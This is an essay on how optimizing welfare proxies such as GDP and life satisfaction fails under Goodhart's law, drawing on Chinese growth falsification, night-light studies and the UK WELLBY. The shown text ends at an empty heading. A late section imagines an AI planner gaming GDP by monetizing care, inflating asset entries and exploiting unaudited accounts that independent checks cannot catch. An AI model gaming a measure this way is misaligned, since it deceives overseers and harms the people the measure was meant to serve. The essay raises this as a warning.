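# What Happens When AI Optimizes GDP, Life Satisfaction and Other Measures of Social Welfare

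## Why governments use proxies for welfare, and what Goodhart's law says

Wellbeing, as philosophers use the word, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Social welfare is the wellbeing of a whole population, combined in some way into one judgement. Governments often say they promote social welfare, but they can't measure it directly, so they use numbers that stand in for it. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Others are average answers to survey questions about life satisfaction, indices that combine income with health and schooling, and records of what people buy, click on or vote for. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about, which is called the true objective.

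A proxy for welfare does little harm when it is only published as a statistic, but problems begin when someone or something tries to raise it. This could be a minister, a provincial official seeking promotion, a social network's ranking system, or an AI system that sets taxes in a simulated economy. An optimizer is any agent, human or machine, that chooses its actions to raise a given number, and optimization pressure is how widely and how hard it searches for ways to do so. Since the 1970s, social scientists have warned that a number under such pressure tends to stop measuring what it used to measure. This warning is usually called Goodhart's law.

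### Theories of wellbeing and the measures that lean on them

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theories name several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

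The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experiences they liked, for life, with no hint that they were unreal. Most people recoil from it because they want to do things, not just seem to do them. That reaction favours desire theories, but Derek Parfit's example of a free and plentiful drug is difficult for those theories. The drug gives no pleasure and causes a fierce craving every morning. An addict satisfies a great many desires by taking it, yet few would call the addict better off. One response is to count only "global" desires, those about the shape of one's life as a whole, since hardly anyone wants a life of addiction. Objective list theories avoid both objections, but they imply that something can be good for people who neither like it nor want it. The dispute is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's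 *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism because of the experience machine alone.

Different measures of welfare assume different theories of wellbeing. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) pairs hedonism with momentary affect (how good people feel from moment to moment) and the global desire theory with life satisfaction, because people are satisfied with their lives to the extent that their lives match their overall desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many psychologists who measure life satisfaction may really be assuming some form of hedonism. The institute's pairing seems better, because rating one's life as a whole means judging it rather than reporting a feeling. The two measures mostly give the same results about what is good or bad for people, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises affect.

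Pleasures and pains are private and hard to compare between people, so economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices and express in money. GDP belongs loosely to this tradition because it values goods at market prices, which give some indication of how much buyers want them. Dolan and Metcalfe observe that social policy has more often used objective lists. An index of health, schooling and income is a list of this kind in numerical form.

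None of these theories yields a quantity that officials can measure directly. Feelings are private. Whether a person's desires have come true can depend on facts the person does not know. An objective list needs weights, and its defenders disagree about what belongs on it. Even if each person's welfare could be measured perfectly, officials would still have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Governments must set budgets before these questions are settled. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth attributes the appeal of proxies to the limits and cost of measurement, and grants that they allow people to make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

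### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks hoping to control inflation adopted targets for the quantity of money in the economy. That quantity can be defined in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that oil shocks and a property boom and bust might have explained some of this. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

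Goodhart stated the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his as the first to mention it. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Others supplied the explanation that a regularity reflects how people behaved before anyone rewarded or punished them based on the statistic, and that these rewards and punishments give them a reason to behave differently.

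Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a similar law independently of Goodhart and, according to Manheim (2020) in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, before him. Under Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will corrupt the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. Some officers delayed recording complaints until they had solved them, which distorted the statistic. Worse, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so the indicator corrupted justice as well. Goodhart's remark covers only the damage to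 the statistic. The difference matters for welfare because a number can become useless without anyone's life getting worse.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", came later, from Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's comment on the official audit of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, quotes this wording. It is too strong, because Goodhart wrote of a tendency, and many measures remain somewhat useful under moderate pressure.

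### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the most widely used account, defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because every imperfect measure is partly noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. In symbols, the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error. A ministry that studies the town with the highest life-satisfaction score is partly studying respondents who happened to be cheerful that week. If true satisfaction and the error both follow bell curves and vary equally between towns, a town that scores two points above the average will be, on average, only one point above it in true satisfaction. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect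 unavoidable. It is also the mildest of the four, because high scorers still tend to be better than the rest and selecting them does not make anything worse.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails in the extreme conditions that hard optimization leads to. For example, in data from countries where people work between 30 and 45 hours a week, longer hours might go with higher incomes and more satisfied workers. A planner that fits a straight line to these data may recommend 90 hours. This could fail because the true relationship is a curve that looks straight over the narrow range of the data, or because a different relationship takes over past some threshold, when people begin to fall ill.

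In *causal* Goodhart, the optimizer acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks the measure's link to welfare. Prosperous districts use a lot of electricity, so electricity consumption is a fair proxy for living standards. But a government that leaves the street lamps on all day will raise consumption without improving living standards.

In the *adversarial* version of Goodhart's law, people manipulate the measure to serve their own goals. If a government promotes local officials for reported growth, some of them will exaggerate it. Economists call one form of this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

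The four varieties often occur together but need different remedies. Better data reduce noise, for example, but don't stop an official from being dishonest. A more powerful optimizer also affects them differently. A machine that searches through millions of policies is far more likely than a committee to find one outside all past experience, so the extremal variety is a particular worry with AI. Manheim and Garrabrant argue more generally that Goodhart effects matter more as optimization becomes more powerful.

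### A worked example with two goods

A small piece of arithmetic from Neth shows how the same proxy can do harm in one place and some good in another. Suppose that only two things matter, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and that the true value of any state of the world is their sum, x + y. Resources are limited. Each further unit of either good doubles what that good costs, and the two costs together may not exceed 20:

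2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The best state splits the resources evenly, with 10 units going to each good. That produces about 3.32 units of each, for a total value of 6.64. But beauty (y) is hard to measure, so the planner, the agent that sets policy, maximizes happiness (x) alone. It ends with y at 0, which still uses 1 unit of resources (2^0 = 1). The remaining 19 produce 4.25 units of happiness, so the true value is 4.25 instead of 6.64.

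Whether this counts as harm depends on where the world started. It is a loss of 1.75 if the world started at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but a gain of 0.25 if it started at (2, 2), which is worth 4. In the second case, optimizing the crude proxy is better than leaving things alone.

But comparing only the end points misses how true value changes along the way. Neither starting state uses all the resources: (3, 3) uses 16 and (2, 2) uses 8. Suppose the planner uses the idle resources first and only then takes resources away from beauty. True value then changes as follows.

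| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 |
| Idle resources all spent on x | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 6, at (4, 2) |
| x at its maximum | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |

In both columns, things get better before they get worse. While there is slack in the system, happiness (x) can rise without any loss of beauty (y). Once the slack is gone, every gain in x reduces y, and each further unit of x reduces it by more. At (4, 2), a small increase in x already reduces y by four times as much, and the last quarter of a unit of x uses up two units of y. A planner that watched only x would see uninterrupted progress. One that stopped at (4, 2) would have kept a gain of 2 from the poorer start and broken even from the richer one.

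The small gain from (2, 2) is also largely due to the rule that beauty cannot fall below zero, as Neth points out. If y could fall to −5, the same planner would raise x to 4.32 and reduce the total to about −0.7. The damage a proxy can do thus depends on how bad the neglected things can get, as it also does in the general theorems on proxy failure. The example also simplifies by assuming a planner with complete control of the world and unlimited time, and a proxy whose only fault is omitting something.

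### Three questions for any welfare number

Real proxies have faults besides omission. The same three questions identify the main ones whether the optimizer is an official, a company's software or an AI planner.

GDP leaves out things that matter to welfare, as Goodhart himself has recently pointed out. *GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of real growth*, which he wrote with David Goodhart, describes someone in middle age who gives up a full-time job to look after an elderly relative at home. GDP falls twice, because the country loses some of the carer's paid work and a care home loses a customer. Yet the relative is in most cases much happier at home. Whatever a measure omits is at risk when an AI optimizes it, because protecting what is omitted does not raise the measure.

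A measure can rise without any change in what it tracks, as in the cases of the street lamps and the clearance rates. Goodhart doubts that it is safe to rely on whoever set the target to notice. Authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may ignore manipulation to claim success.

Only proxies that depend on what people feel, want or choose can be raised by changing the people measured. Parfit's drug raises the count of satisfied desires by creating desires that are easy to satisfy. Global desires can be manipulated in a similar way, which the philosopher Michael Plant calls automaximisation. According to the Happier Lives Institute's summary of his argument, if only the desires people choose for themselves matter, they could make their lives go as well as possible by choosing to want trivial things, such as having hair. An optimizer with influence over what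 people want could make that choice for them, raising satisfaction scores without changing their circumstances.

Whether that would be a failure depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist has to count a lasting good mood as a real gain, even if a pill or an experience machine produced it. Someone who thinks knowledge and friendship are good in themselves will say people in that mood may have lost most of what made their lives worth living.

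## GDP: growth targets for Chinese officials and inflated national accounts

Statisticians can count GDP in several ways, which should all give the same answer. Take a loaf of bread. A farmer sells wheat to a miller for £1, the miller sells flour to a baker for £2, and the baker sells the loaf to a family for £4. Sales come to £7, but GDP rises by only £4, because the price of the loaf already covers the wheat and the flour. One method adds up value added, which is what each business sells minus what it buys from other businesses (here £1, £1 and £2). Another adds up spending on final goods:

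GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

Statisticians can also calculate GDP by adding up the incomes, mainly wages and profits, that people and firms earn from production. "Gross" means that nothing is deducted for wear and tear, so replacing a worn-out machine adds as much to GDP as buying an extra one.

### What the total leaves out

GDP values state schooling and similar services at what they cost to provide, because they usually have no market price. It leaves out most unpaid work in the home, so a restaurant dinner counts in full but a dinner cooked at home counts only for its ingredients. It also leaves out leisure, so it would rise if everyone gave up their holidays to work. An extra million pounds adds the same amount whether it goes to one rich man or to a thousand poor families. When a country fells its forests, GDP counts the timber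 as output without subtracting the trees. It also counts rebuilding after a flood without subtracting the lost houses, so spending that only repairs damage raises GDP.

Simon Kuznets, who produced the first official estimates of American national income, warned the US Senate in his 1934 report that the welfare of a nation could "scarcely be inferred" from them. He pointed out that his total did not show how income was distributed, or how hard and unpleasant it had been to earn. He also left out the work of housewives because he had no reliable way to value it. These gaps are one reason for the UN's new dashboard of 31 indicators.

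### A correction in units of consumption

The omissions from GDP would matter less if they were small or all moved with it. Checking this requires a measure that includes some of them, such as the one Jones and Klenow (2016) built in *Beyond GDP?* from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality.

They imagine a person who is about to live a whole life in some country without knowing who he will be. He may be rich or poor, overworked or idle, and he may die young. What fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States exactly as attractive to him as a random life in, say, France? That fraction, written λ, is the country's welfare relative to the United States. In the simplest version of the calculation, with no economic growth and no discounting of the future,

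log λ = [(e − e_US) / e_US] × u + log(c / c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ_US²).

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, σ² measures how unequal consumption is, and u is the value of an average year of life in the country. Longer lives, more consumption and more leisure raise the total. Inequality lowers it because the formula uses logarithms, which make an extra £100 worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

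Jones and Klenow based their main results on household surveys from 13 countries, which let them replace some of these simplifications with data and also count inequality in working hours. The results for France and China are very different.

| | United States | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 100 | 67.2 | 10.1 |
| Life expectancy (years) | 77.4 | 80.1 | 71.7 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 | 888 |
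| Consumption as a share of income | 90% | 79% | 66% |
| Welfare, λ (US = 100) | 100 | 91.8 | 6.3 |

The surveys date from the mid-2000s. France's GDP per person was a third lower than America's, but longer lives, shorter working hours and less inequality made up for most of the difference. China was further behind the United States in welfare than in income. This was partly because Chinese lives were shorter, but the largest deduction, about 27%, reflects the low share of income that the Chinese consumed. Much of the rest went into investment, which counts fully towards GDP in the year it is made. Jones and Klenow accept that this investment may raise later consumption, so their figure probably understates where China was heading. They find that correcting for this makes only a modest difference.

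Any formula of this kind depends on value judgments, including how much a year of life is worth. Jones and Klenow set that value so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. Because they value a year of life less where people consume less, Malawi's score falls less for a life expectancy of 50 than South Africa's does for one of 61. They concede that the small weight this gives to early death in very poor countries "seems extreme", and show that valuing every lost year at the American rate makes poor countries look even worse. They also leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom.

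### The case for GDP

Nicholas Oulton, a British economist, argued in *Hooray for GDP!* (2012) that critics fault GDP for not measuring welfare, which it was never meant to do. GDP measures output, which is one component of welfare, and across countries it is correlated with longer lives and fewer infant deaths. Jones and Klenow's own results support him up to a point. Across their 13 countries, the correlation between GDP per person and their welfare measure is 0.98. GDP growth can also understate gains in welfare. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare on their measure grew faster than income, by an average of 3.1% a year against 2.1%, largely because people were living longer.

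Across the countries in the sample, welfare and income have a correlation of 0.98, but the typical country's welfare differs from its income by about 35%. Both figures can be true because incomes vary by a factor of more than 64, and a gap of about a third is small compared with that range. GDP is therefore an excellent guide to whether people live better in France or in Malawi, but a much poorer guide for a minister choosing between two policies that would each change output by 1%.

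The correlation also comes from countries under ordinary conditions, so it doesn't show what would happen to welfare in a country whose officials did everything they could to raise GDP. To learn that, we have to look at officials with a strong incentive to raise it.

### Did growth win promotion in China?

China is the usual example of a government that targets GDP. The central government sets a national growth target each year, and provinces, cities and counties set their own. Higher-ranking Communist Party officials, rather than voters, decide whether local leaders advance. According to a popular theory, the party ran promotions as a tournament in which the leaders with the fastest-growing economies moved up, and this competition helps explain China's rise.

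The best-known evidence comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which found that between 1979 and 1995, stronger economic performance made top provincial leaders more likely to be promoted and less likely to be removed.

Later work has not supported this finding. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, report that an earlier team, which included Tao, could not reproduce it after correcting errors in the data. Their own study of provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020 compares each leader with himself at different times, so that fixed traits such as talent or ambition can't distort the result. It also uses changes at the top of the party, which gave some provincial leaders a patron and deprived others of one. They found that having worked closely with the country's top leader improved a provincial leader's chances of promotion, but growth did not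 improve them in any period.

In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2021) also found no correlation between growth and promotion among leaders of prefectures, the tier below provinces. He re-ran the analyses in the main papers that had reported a correlation, and concluded that their results came from data errors or disappeared under reasonable changes to the statistical model. He did find a correlation among county leaders, but grants that this is not strong evidence of cause and effect.

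So China may not have promoted the officials who delivered the most growth. But an official might pursue a growth target even if meeting it doesn't guarantee promotion, because he believes that it counts or fears the consequences of missing it. Wiebe also mentions that a 1994 tax reform moved revenue to the central government, and local governments may have pursued growth to make up the shortfall.

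It is also possible that superiors rewarded the reported figure rather than the real achievement. *The Limits of Meritocracy* presents evidence of this for a different target, the enforcement of the One Child Policy. The results mayors reported predicted their promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. The paper suggests that the government sincerely wanted to promote able people and underestimated how hard their performance was to verify. Su and Tao are more cynical about the whole appraisal system. They argue that local officials manipulate the statistics so easily that the results are practically useless for deciding whom to promote.

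### Growth that was real and costly

An official can raise GDP by producing more of what it counts while sacrificing what it leaves out. Wang Chengbing, for example, was the Communist Party chief of Jinxi, a county in the south-eastern Chinese province of Jiangxi. According to the party's anti-corruption agency, as reported in Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026), Wang brought heavily polluting chemical firms into a local industrial park to achieve quick growth. When the firms broke pollution limits, he allegedly pressed the environmental authorities to be lenient, and some firms kept producing illegally for a long time despite repeated public complaints.

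The chemicals were real output and belonged in GDP. GDP did not count the dirty air or water as a loss, and if residents later paid for filters or medical treatment, that spending would have raised GDP again. The accusations come from a disciplinary body running a political campaign, so they are weak evidence of what any one official was thinking, but GDP would have counted the chemicals and left out the pollution whatever Wang's motives were.

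Debt works similarly, except that the cost comes later. A road or tourist attraction adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. The same agency accused a former vice mayor of Handan, in northern China, of launching several relocation projects despite severe shortages of money. An analyst in the South China Morning Post's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?* (2026) said some places were still dealing with debts from showcase projects of a decade ago.

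### Growth that existed only in the accounts

Inflating a GDP figure is easier than building a chemical plant. Chinese local officials were well placed to inflate theirs because local statistical offices depended on them for budgets and promotions. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much this distorted the national accounts.

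The provinces' GDP figures should sum to the national figure, which the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing calculates separately. In the 1990s the provincial sum was lower than the national figure. After 2003 it was higher, and from the mid-2000s it exceeded national GDP by about 5%. When GDP is broken down by production, the whole excess was in industry. When it is broken down by spending, the excess was in investment, where by 2016 the provincial total exceeded the bureau's by about 13% of GDP. There was almost no gap in household consumption.

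This pattern reflects which figures were easiest to falsify. Consumption figures came from household surveys, but investment figures came from local governments' reports on their own projects. Nobody audited these reports, and there was no penalty for false ones. Inflated investment left the provincial accounts out of balance, so local offices entered whatever figure for trade with other places would make them balance.

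The national bureau knew about the problem and marked the provincial figures down, so the 5% gap doesn't show that China's official GDP was wrong. It only shows how much the bureau corrected. To judge whether it corrected enough, Chen and colleagues turned to value-added tax, which until 2018 took 17% of value added from nearly all industrial firms. Two things make this revenue difficult to exaggerate. Computers at the tax authority match each firm's claimed purchases against its suppliers' sales, and a local government that overstated its revenue would lose real money, since much of the tax goes to Beijing. If industrial output and tax revenue grow at the same rate, then

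true industrial output this year = true industrial output last year × (1 + growth of tax revenue).

The official figures looked roughly right by this test until about 2007, but not afterwards. From 2009 to 2016 the tax revenue grew by about 5.3% a year, 3.4 percentage points less than official industrial output. Industry makes up about a third of the Chinese economy, so correcting it alone lowers average GDP growth for 2010 to 2016 from 11.5% to 10.4% a year (before adjusting for inflation). Similar corrections to wholesale and retail trade and to construction also lower it, to about 9.7%, which is 1.8 points below the official rate.

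This correction depends heavily on the assumption that tax revenue tracks output. China changed its tax rules several times in these years, and a new deduction can reduce revenue even when output hasn't fallen. Chen and colleagues start their correction in 2010 to avoid the largest such change and argue that the others had little effect. As a check, they estimated how satellite images of lights, electricity use, rail freight, trade and national tax revenue had related to local GDP before 2008, and used that relationship to predict GDP afterwards. This too suggested that the official corrections had become too small, but by less than the tax method did. The version that runs to 2016, which adjusts only industry, puts average growth at 10.9%, which is 0.6 points below the official figure, compared with 1.1 points under the tax method. It seems safe to say that official growth was too high,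 but the size of the overstatement is less certain.

The tax method can also be tested against confessions. After corruption investigations in which the charges included overstating GDP, Liaoning and Inner Mongolia cut their GDP figures to about 22% and 11% below those of the year before. The tax method had put the overstatement at 9% and 15%, respectively. It identified the right provinces but would not have predicted the size of either revision.

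### Comparing reported growth with night-time lights

China's statistics may be unusual, but in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) looked for the same behaviour in autocracies generally. Places become brighter at night as their economies grow, and satellites can measure this light without relying on government statistics. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, and uses Freedom House's ratings of political freedom to separate democracies from autocracies.

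Lights are too crude to show one country's true growth in a given year, so Martinez compares how much reported GDP rises for a given increase in light in democracies and autocracies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4% more in autocracies. If light has the same relationship to real growth under both kinds of government, the extra percentage point is exaggeration. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% becomes a reported 2.7%. Over 21 years, growth of 2% a year makes an economy 52% larger, while 2.7% makes it appear 75% larger.

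The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many other ways in which autocracies may differ, including economic structure and level of development. Economic structure matters because an economy that depends on oil or farming, for example, might grow without getting much brighter. The gap was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate and where they faced fewer obstacles to doing so, a pattern that dependence on oil or farming would not easily explain. The 35% figure is an average, so it can't be used to correct the accounts of any one country.

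All governments would like to look successful, Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), but a free press and an independent legislature make lying riskier. Only five of the world's 20 fastest-growing economies in the period were democracies by reported figures, compared with ten after his adjustment. Martinez also found that the exaggeration was concentrated in investment and government spending, and that autocracies did not inflate foreign trade figures, since other countries keep records of the same shipments. Chen and colleagues, using entirely different data, found inflated investment figures in China's provinces. In both studies, the exaggeration was concentrated in parts of GDP that outsiders could not check.

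### What Beijing had changed by 2026

China's leaders have known about these problems for years. China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* describes how, since 2012, they have gradually widened the criteria for judging officials, who were once judged largely on GDP growth. The national statistics bureau took over the calculation of provincial GDP beginning with the 2019 figures, which removed local offices' easiest opportunity to fabricate it. In 2024 the legislature amended the Statistics Law to punish falsification more severely.

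The latest effort was an internal party campaign that ran from late February to July 2026. It concentrated on leading officials at county level and above, according to Xinhua's *CPC launches education campaign to promote sound performance mindset* (2026). Its message was that officials should be judged by improvements in people's wellbeing and by lasting results, even when these are slow to appear. In June the party publicized cases from Nanning, Jiuquan and Hangzhou. Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, called them the clearest examples yet of the behaviour the campaign was meant to stop.

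China still sets growth targets, though in a milder form. The legislature approved a target of 4.5 to 5% for 2026, the lowest since 1991 according to the USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), a publication of a US congressional commission on China. In the new five-year plan, the government promises only to keep growth "within a reasonable range" and will set a number each year, according to China Daily's *Xi Focus*. Provinces still announce their own growth targets.

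It is less clear what an ambitious mayor should now do differently. Near the start of the campaign, Tang Dajie, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing had stressed benefits to the people without explaining how it would change the appraisal of growth. The party later announced at a meeting that the campaign had resolved the main problems, according to the Daily News of Botswana, but it was judging its own work. "People's wellbeing" is a better goal than GDP, but superiors will still judge it by numbers, and local officials may learn to manipulate those too.

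### An AI system that maximizes GDP

There is no public record of a government assigning an AI system to maximize GDP, so we can only infer what such a system might do from the accounting rules and from what human officials have already done.

One of the simplest ways to raise GDP would be to move unpaid care into the market. Suppose two neighbours each look after their own frail father unpaid. If each instead hires the other for £30,000 a year, GDP rises by £60,000, and the fathers receive about as much care as before, from someone they know less well. A planner could encourage this shift across a country by subsidizing care homes and taxing households in which one adult has no paid job. Some families would welcome the change and others would hate it, but GDP would rise just as much in either case.

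Trade between AI systems can inflate GDP only if the buyers can record their purchases as final goods. If one company's system sells another a market forecast for £1 million and buys a different forecast for the same price, each company's sales equal its purchases, so the trades add no value and GDP doesn't change. But software and research already count as investment, and the international accounting standard adopted in 2025 extends this to data. If the companies instead sold each other databases for £1 million each, and each buyer recorded its purchase as a lasting asset, GDP would rise by £2 million. Even if the databases became worthless within a month, the loss would not be subtracted, because GDP is measured before depreciation.

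A statistical office might catch this, as the national bureau caught some of the figures that provinces invented. But officials in the Chinese provinces and in the autocracies Martinez studied found the unaudited parts of the accounts without much help from computers. A system that could search every accounting rule for entries that nobody verifies would probably find more. Independent measures such as night-time light would help only while the optimizer lacked a reason or the means to raise them too.

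A GDP planner might also neglect some of the largest benefits of AI, because free services add little to GDP however useful they are. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that these tools had been worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024, most of which GDP does not record. A planner rewarded for GDP would have a reason to charge for such services, even if fewer people then used them.

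The most serious possibility is that output could rise while most people became poorer. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In this model, growth comes from adding computing power, wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. Wages need not fall, because a shrinking share of a growing GDP can still be a larger amount. But GDP doesn't show whether wages are rising or collapsing.

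Suppose GDP grows from 100 to 130 while household consumption falls from 60 to 50, because nearly all the new output consists of data centres and the power stations to run them. The planner has achieved 30% growth by its own measure, but on Jones and Klenow's measure the fall in consumption alone has reduced welfare by about 17%, before counting any rise in inequality. Investment on this scale could make much higher consumption possible later, as Jones and Klenow acknowledge in China's case. But a planner scored on GDP gains nothing by using the extra output for household consumption, because another data centre adds as much to GDP as consumer goods of the same value.

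## Life satisfaction: the British Treasury's WELLBY and national happiness indexes

Since April 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of adults, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). GDP measures what people buy, but people answering this question decide for themselves what matters, so their answers can reflect a carer's exhaustion or a polluted river as well as a pay rise.

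The British Treasury assigns a monetary value to these answers so that officials can compare, say, a counselling programme with a flood barrier. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) developed. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Raising one person's score by two points for six months produces one WELLBY, and so does raising ten people's scores by a tenth of a point for a year.

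### Turning survey answers into pounds

The method has two steps. Officials first estimate how much a policy changes life satisfaction. They do this by comparing the scores of people it affected with those of similar people it didn't affect, ideally in a randomized trial, rather than by asking people how much the policy helped them. Under HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), they should put less trust in comparisons made at a single point in time, because people who join a choir, for example, may already have been more cheerful than those who don't. Unemployment has one of the best-established effects. Unemployed people in Britain score about 0.46 points lower than people in work, even after researchers allow for their lower incomes, and their scores stay low for as long as they are out of work.

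In the second step, officials multiply the change by £13,000, the Treasury's value for one WELLBY in 2019 prices. If a policy raises trial participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the gain is worth 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person in each year.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one is based on the £70,158 that the government already assigns to a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year lived in full health. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is no better than being dead. A QALY is therefore equivalent to seven points of life satisfaction, each worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

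The Treasury derives the higher estimate from the effect of income on life satisfaction. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and in the study the Treasury uses, the coefficient on log income is 1.96 when converted to the 0 to 10 scale. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, an extra pound therefore adds 1.96 / 30,673 points. At that rate, a whole point is worth £30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649. Rounding the two estimates gives the official range of £10,000 to £16,000.

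These inputs are uncertain. A small British sample rated a life satisfaction score of about 2 as no better than death, rather than the assumed 1. Using 2 would mean dividing the value of a QALY by six points instead of seven, which would raise the lower estimate to about £11,700.

The Treasury updates the price with the formula

value now = £13,000 × (prices now / prices in 2019) × (GDP per person now / GDP per person in 2019)^1.3,

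with GDP per person adjusted for inflation. The last term raises the price as people get richer, because it then takes more pounds to buy the same satisfaction. The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the LSE, puts the value at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

To show how officials might use the unit, the Treasury compares two imaginary programmes for patients in deprived areas whose doctors have referred them for support. The last row of the table adds the value of the gains at £13,000 per WELLBY.

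| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 12 weeks, in a group |
| Cost per person | £2,000 | £550 |
| Gain in life satisfaction | 0.8 at the end, 0.6 after a year | 0.7 during the programme, 0.5 afterwards |
| Average gain over the first year | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Cost per WELLBY | £3,158 | £1,000 |
| Value of the gain | about £8,200 | £7,150 |

Both programmes are worth far more than they cost. A budget of £1 million would buy about 317 WELLBYs from the first programme and 1,000 from the second. The first does slightly more for each patient, but the extra 0.083 points cost an extra £1,450, or £17,400 per WELLBY. That is above even the Treasury's high value, so the second programme would be the better choice even if there were enough money to offer every patient either one.

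### How much Whitehall uses it

Departments must follow the Green Book, the Treasury's general handbook for assessing public spending, when they propose to spend significant sums. The current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, in force since February 2026, defines the WELLBY but refers officials to the 2021 guidance for its value. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. Reeves mentioned both documents and offered a meeting with a minister, but announced no update, according to the parliamentary record in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

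Accounts differ on how much officials use the method. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* describes it as widely applied. One of its examples is a 2022 strategy in which the government estimated that raising life satisfaction in the lowest-scoring quarter of places to the national average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. But *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026), by the charity Carnegie UK, reports that uptake is uneven across departments, that use is optional, and that the method is still considered experimental in many areas. It contrasts this with New Zealand, where the finance ministry gives all departments a spreadsheet of nearly 300 standard values, including WELLBYs, for their budget bids. Carnegie UK's description seems closer to the truth, since a list of examples doesn't show that departments use the method routinely.

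The WELLBY is also harder for some departments to use than for others. *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision-making* (Krekel, Layard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the culture department welcomed it because culture is difficult to value in other ways. The business department has a much harder task, because it has to work out how a research subsidy will eventually affect anyone's satisfaction.

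Routine use of WELLBYs could change what the government buys. Richard Layard, an LSE economist and a leading advocate of the method, ranks policies by the wellbeing they produce per pound. In *A waste of taxpayers' money?*, he puts the return on extra community police as high as £12 for every £1 spent, while roads and bridges drop in the ranking. For now, officials following the Green Book are not supposed to choose projects on such ratios alone, and no British official's career depends on producing WELLBYs. The measure is under little optimization pressure, so we can't learn from Britain's experience how well it would survive as a target.

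### Adaptation and shifting scales

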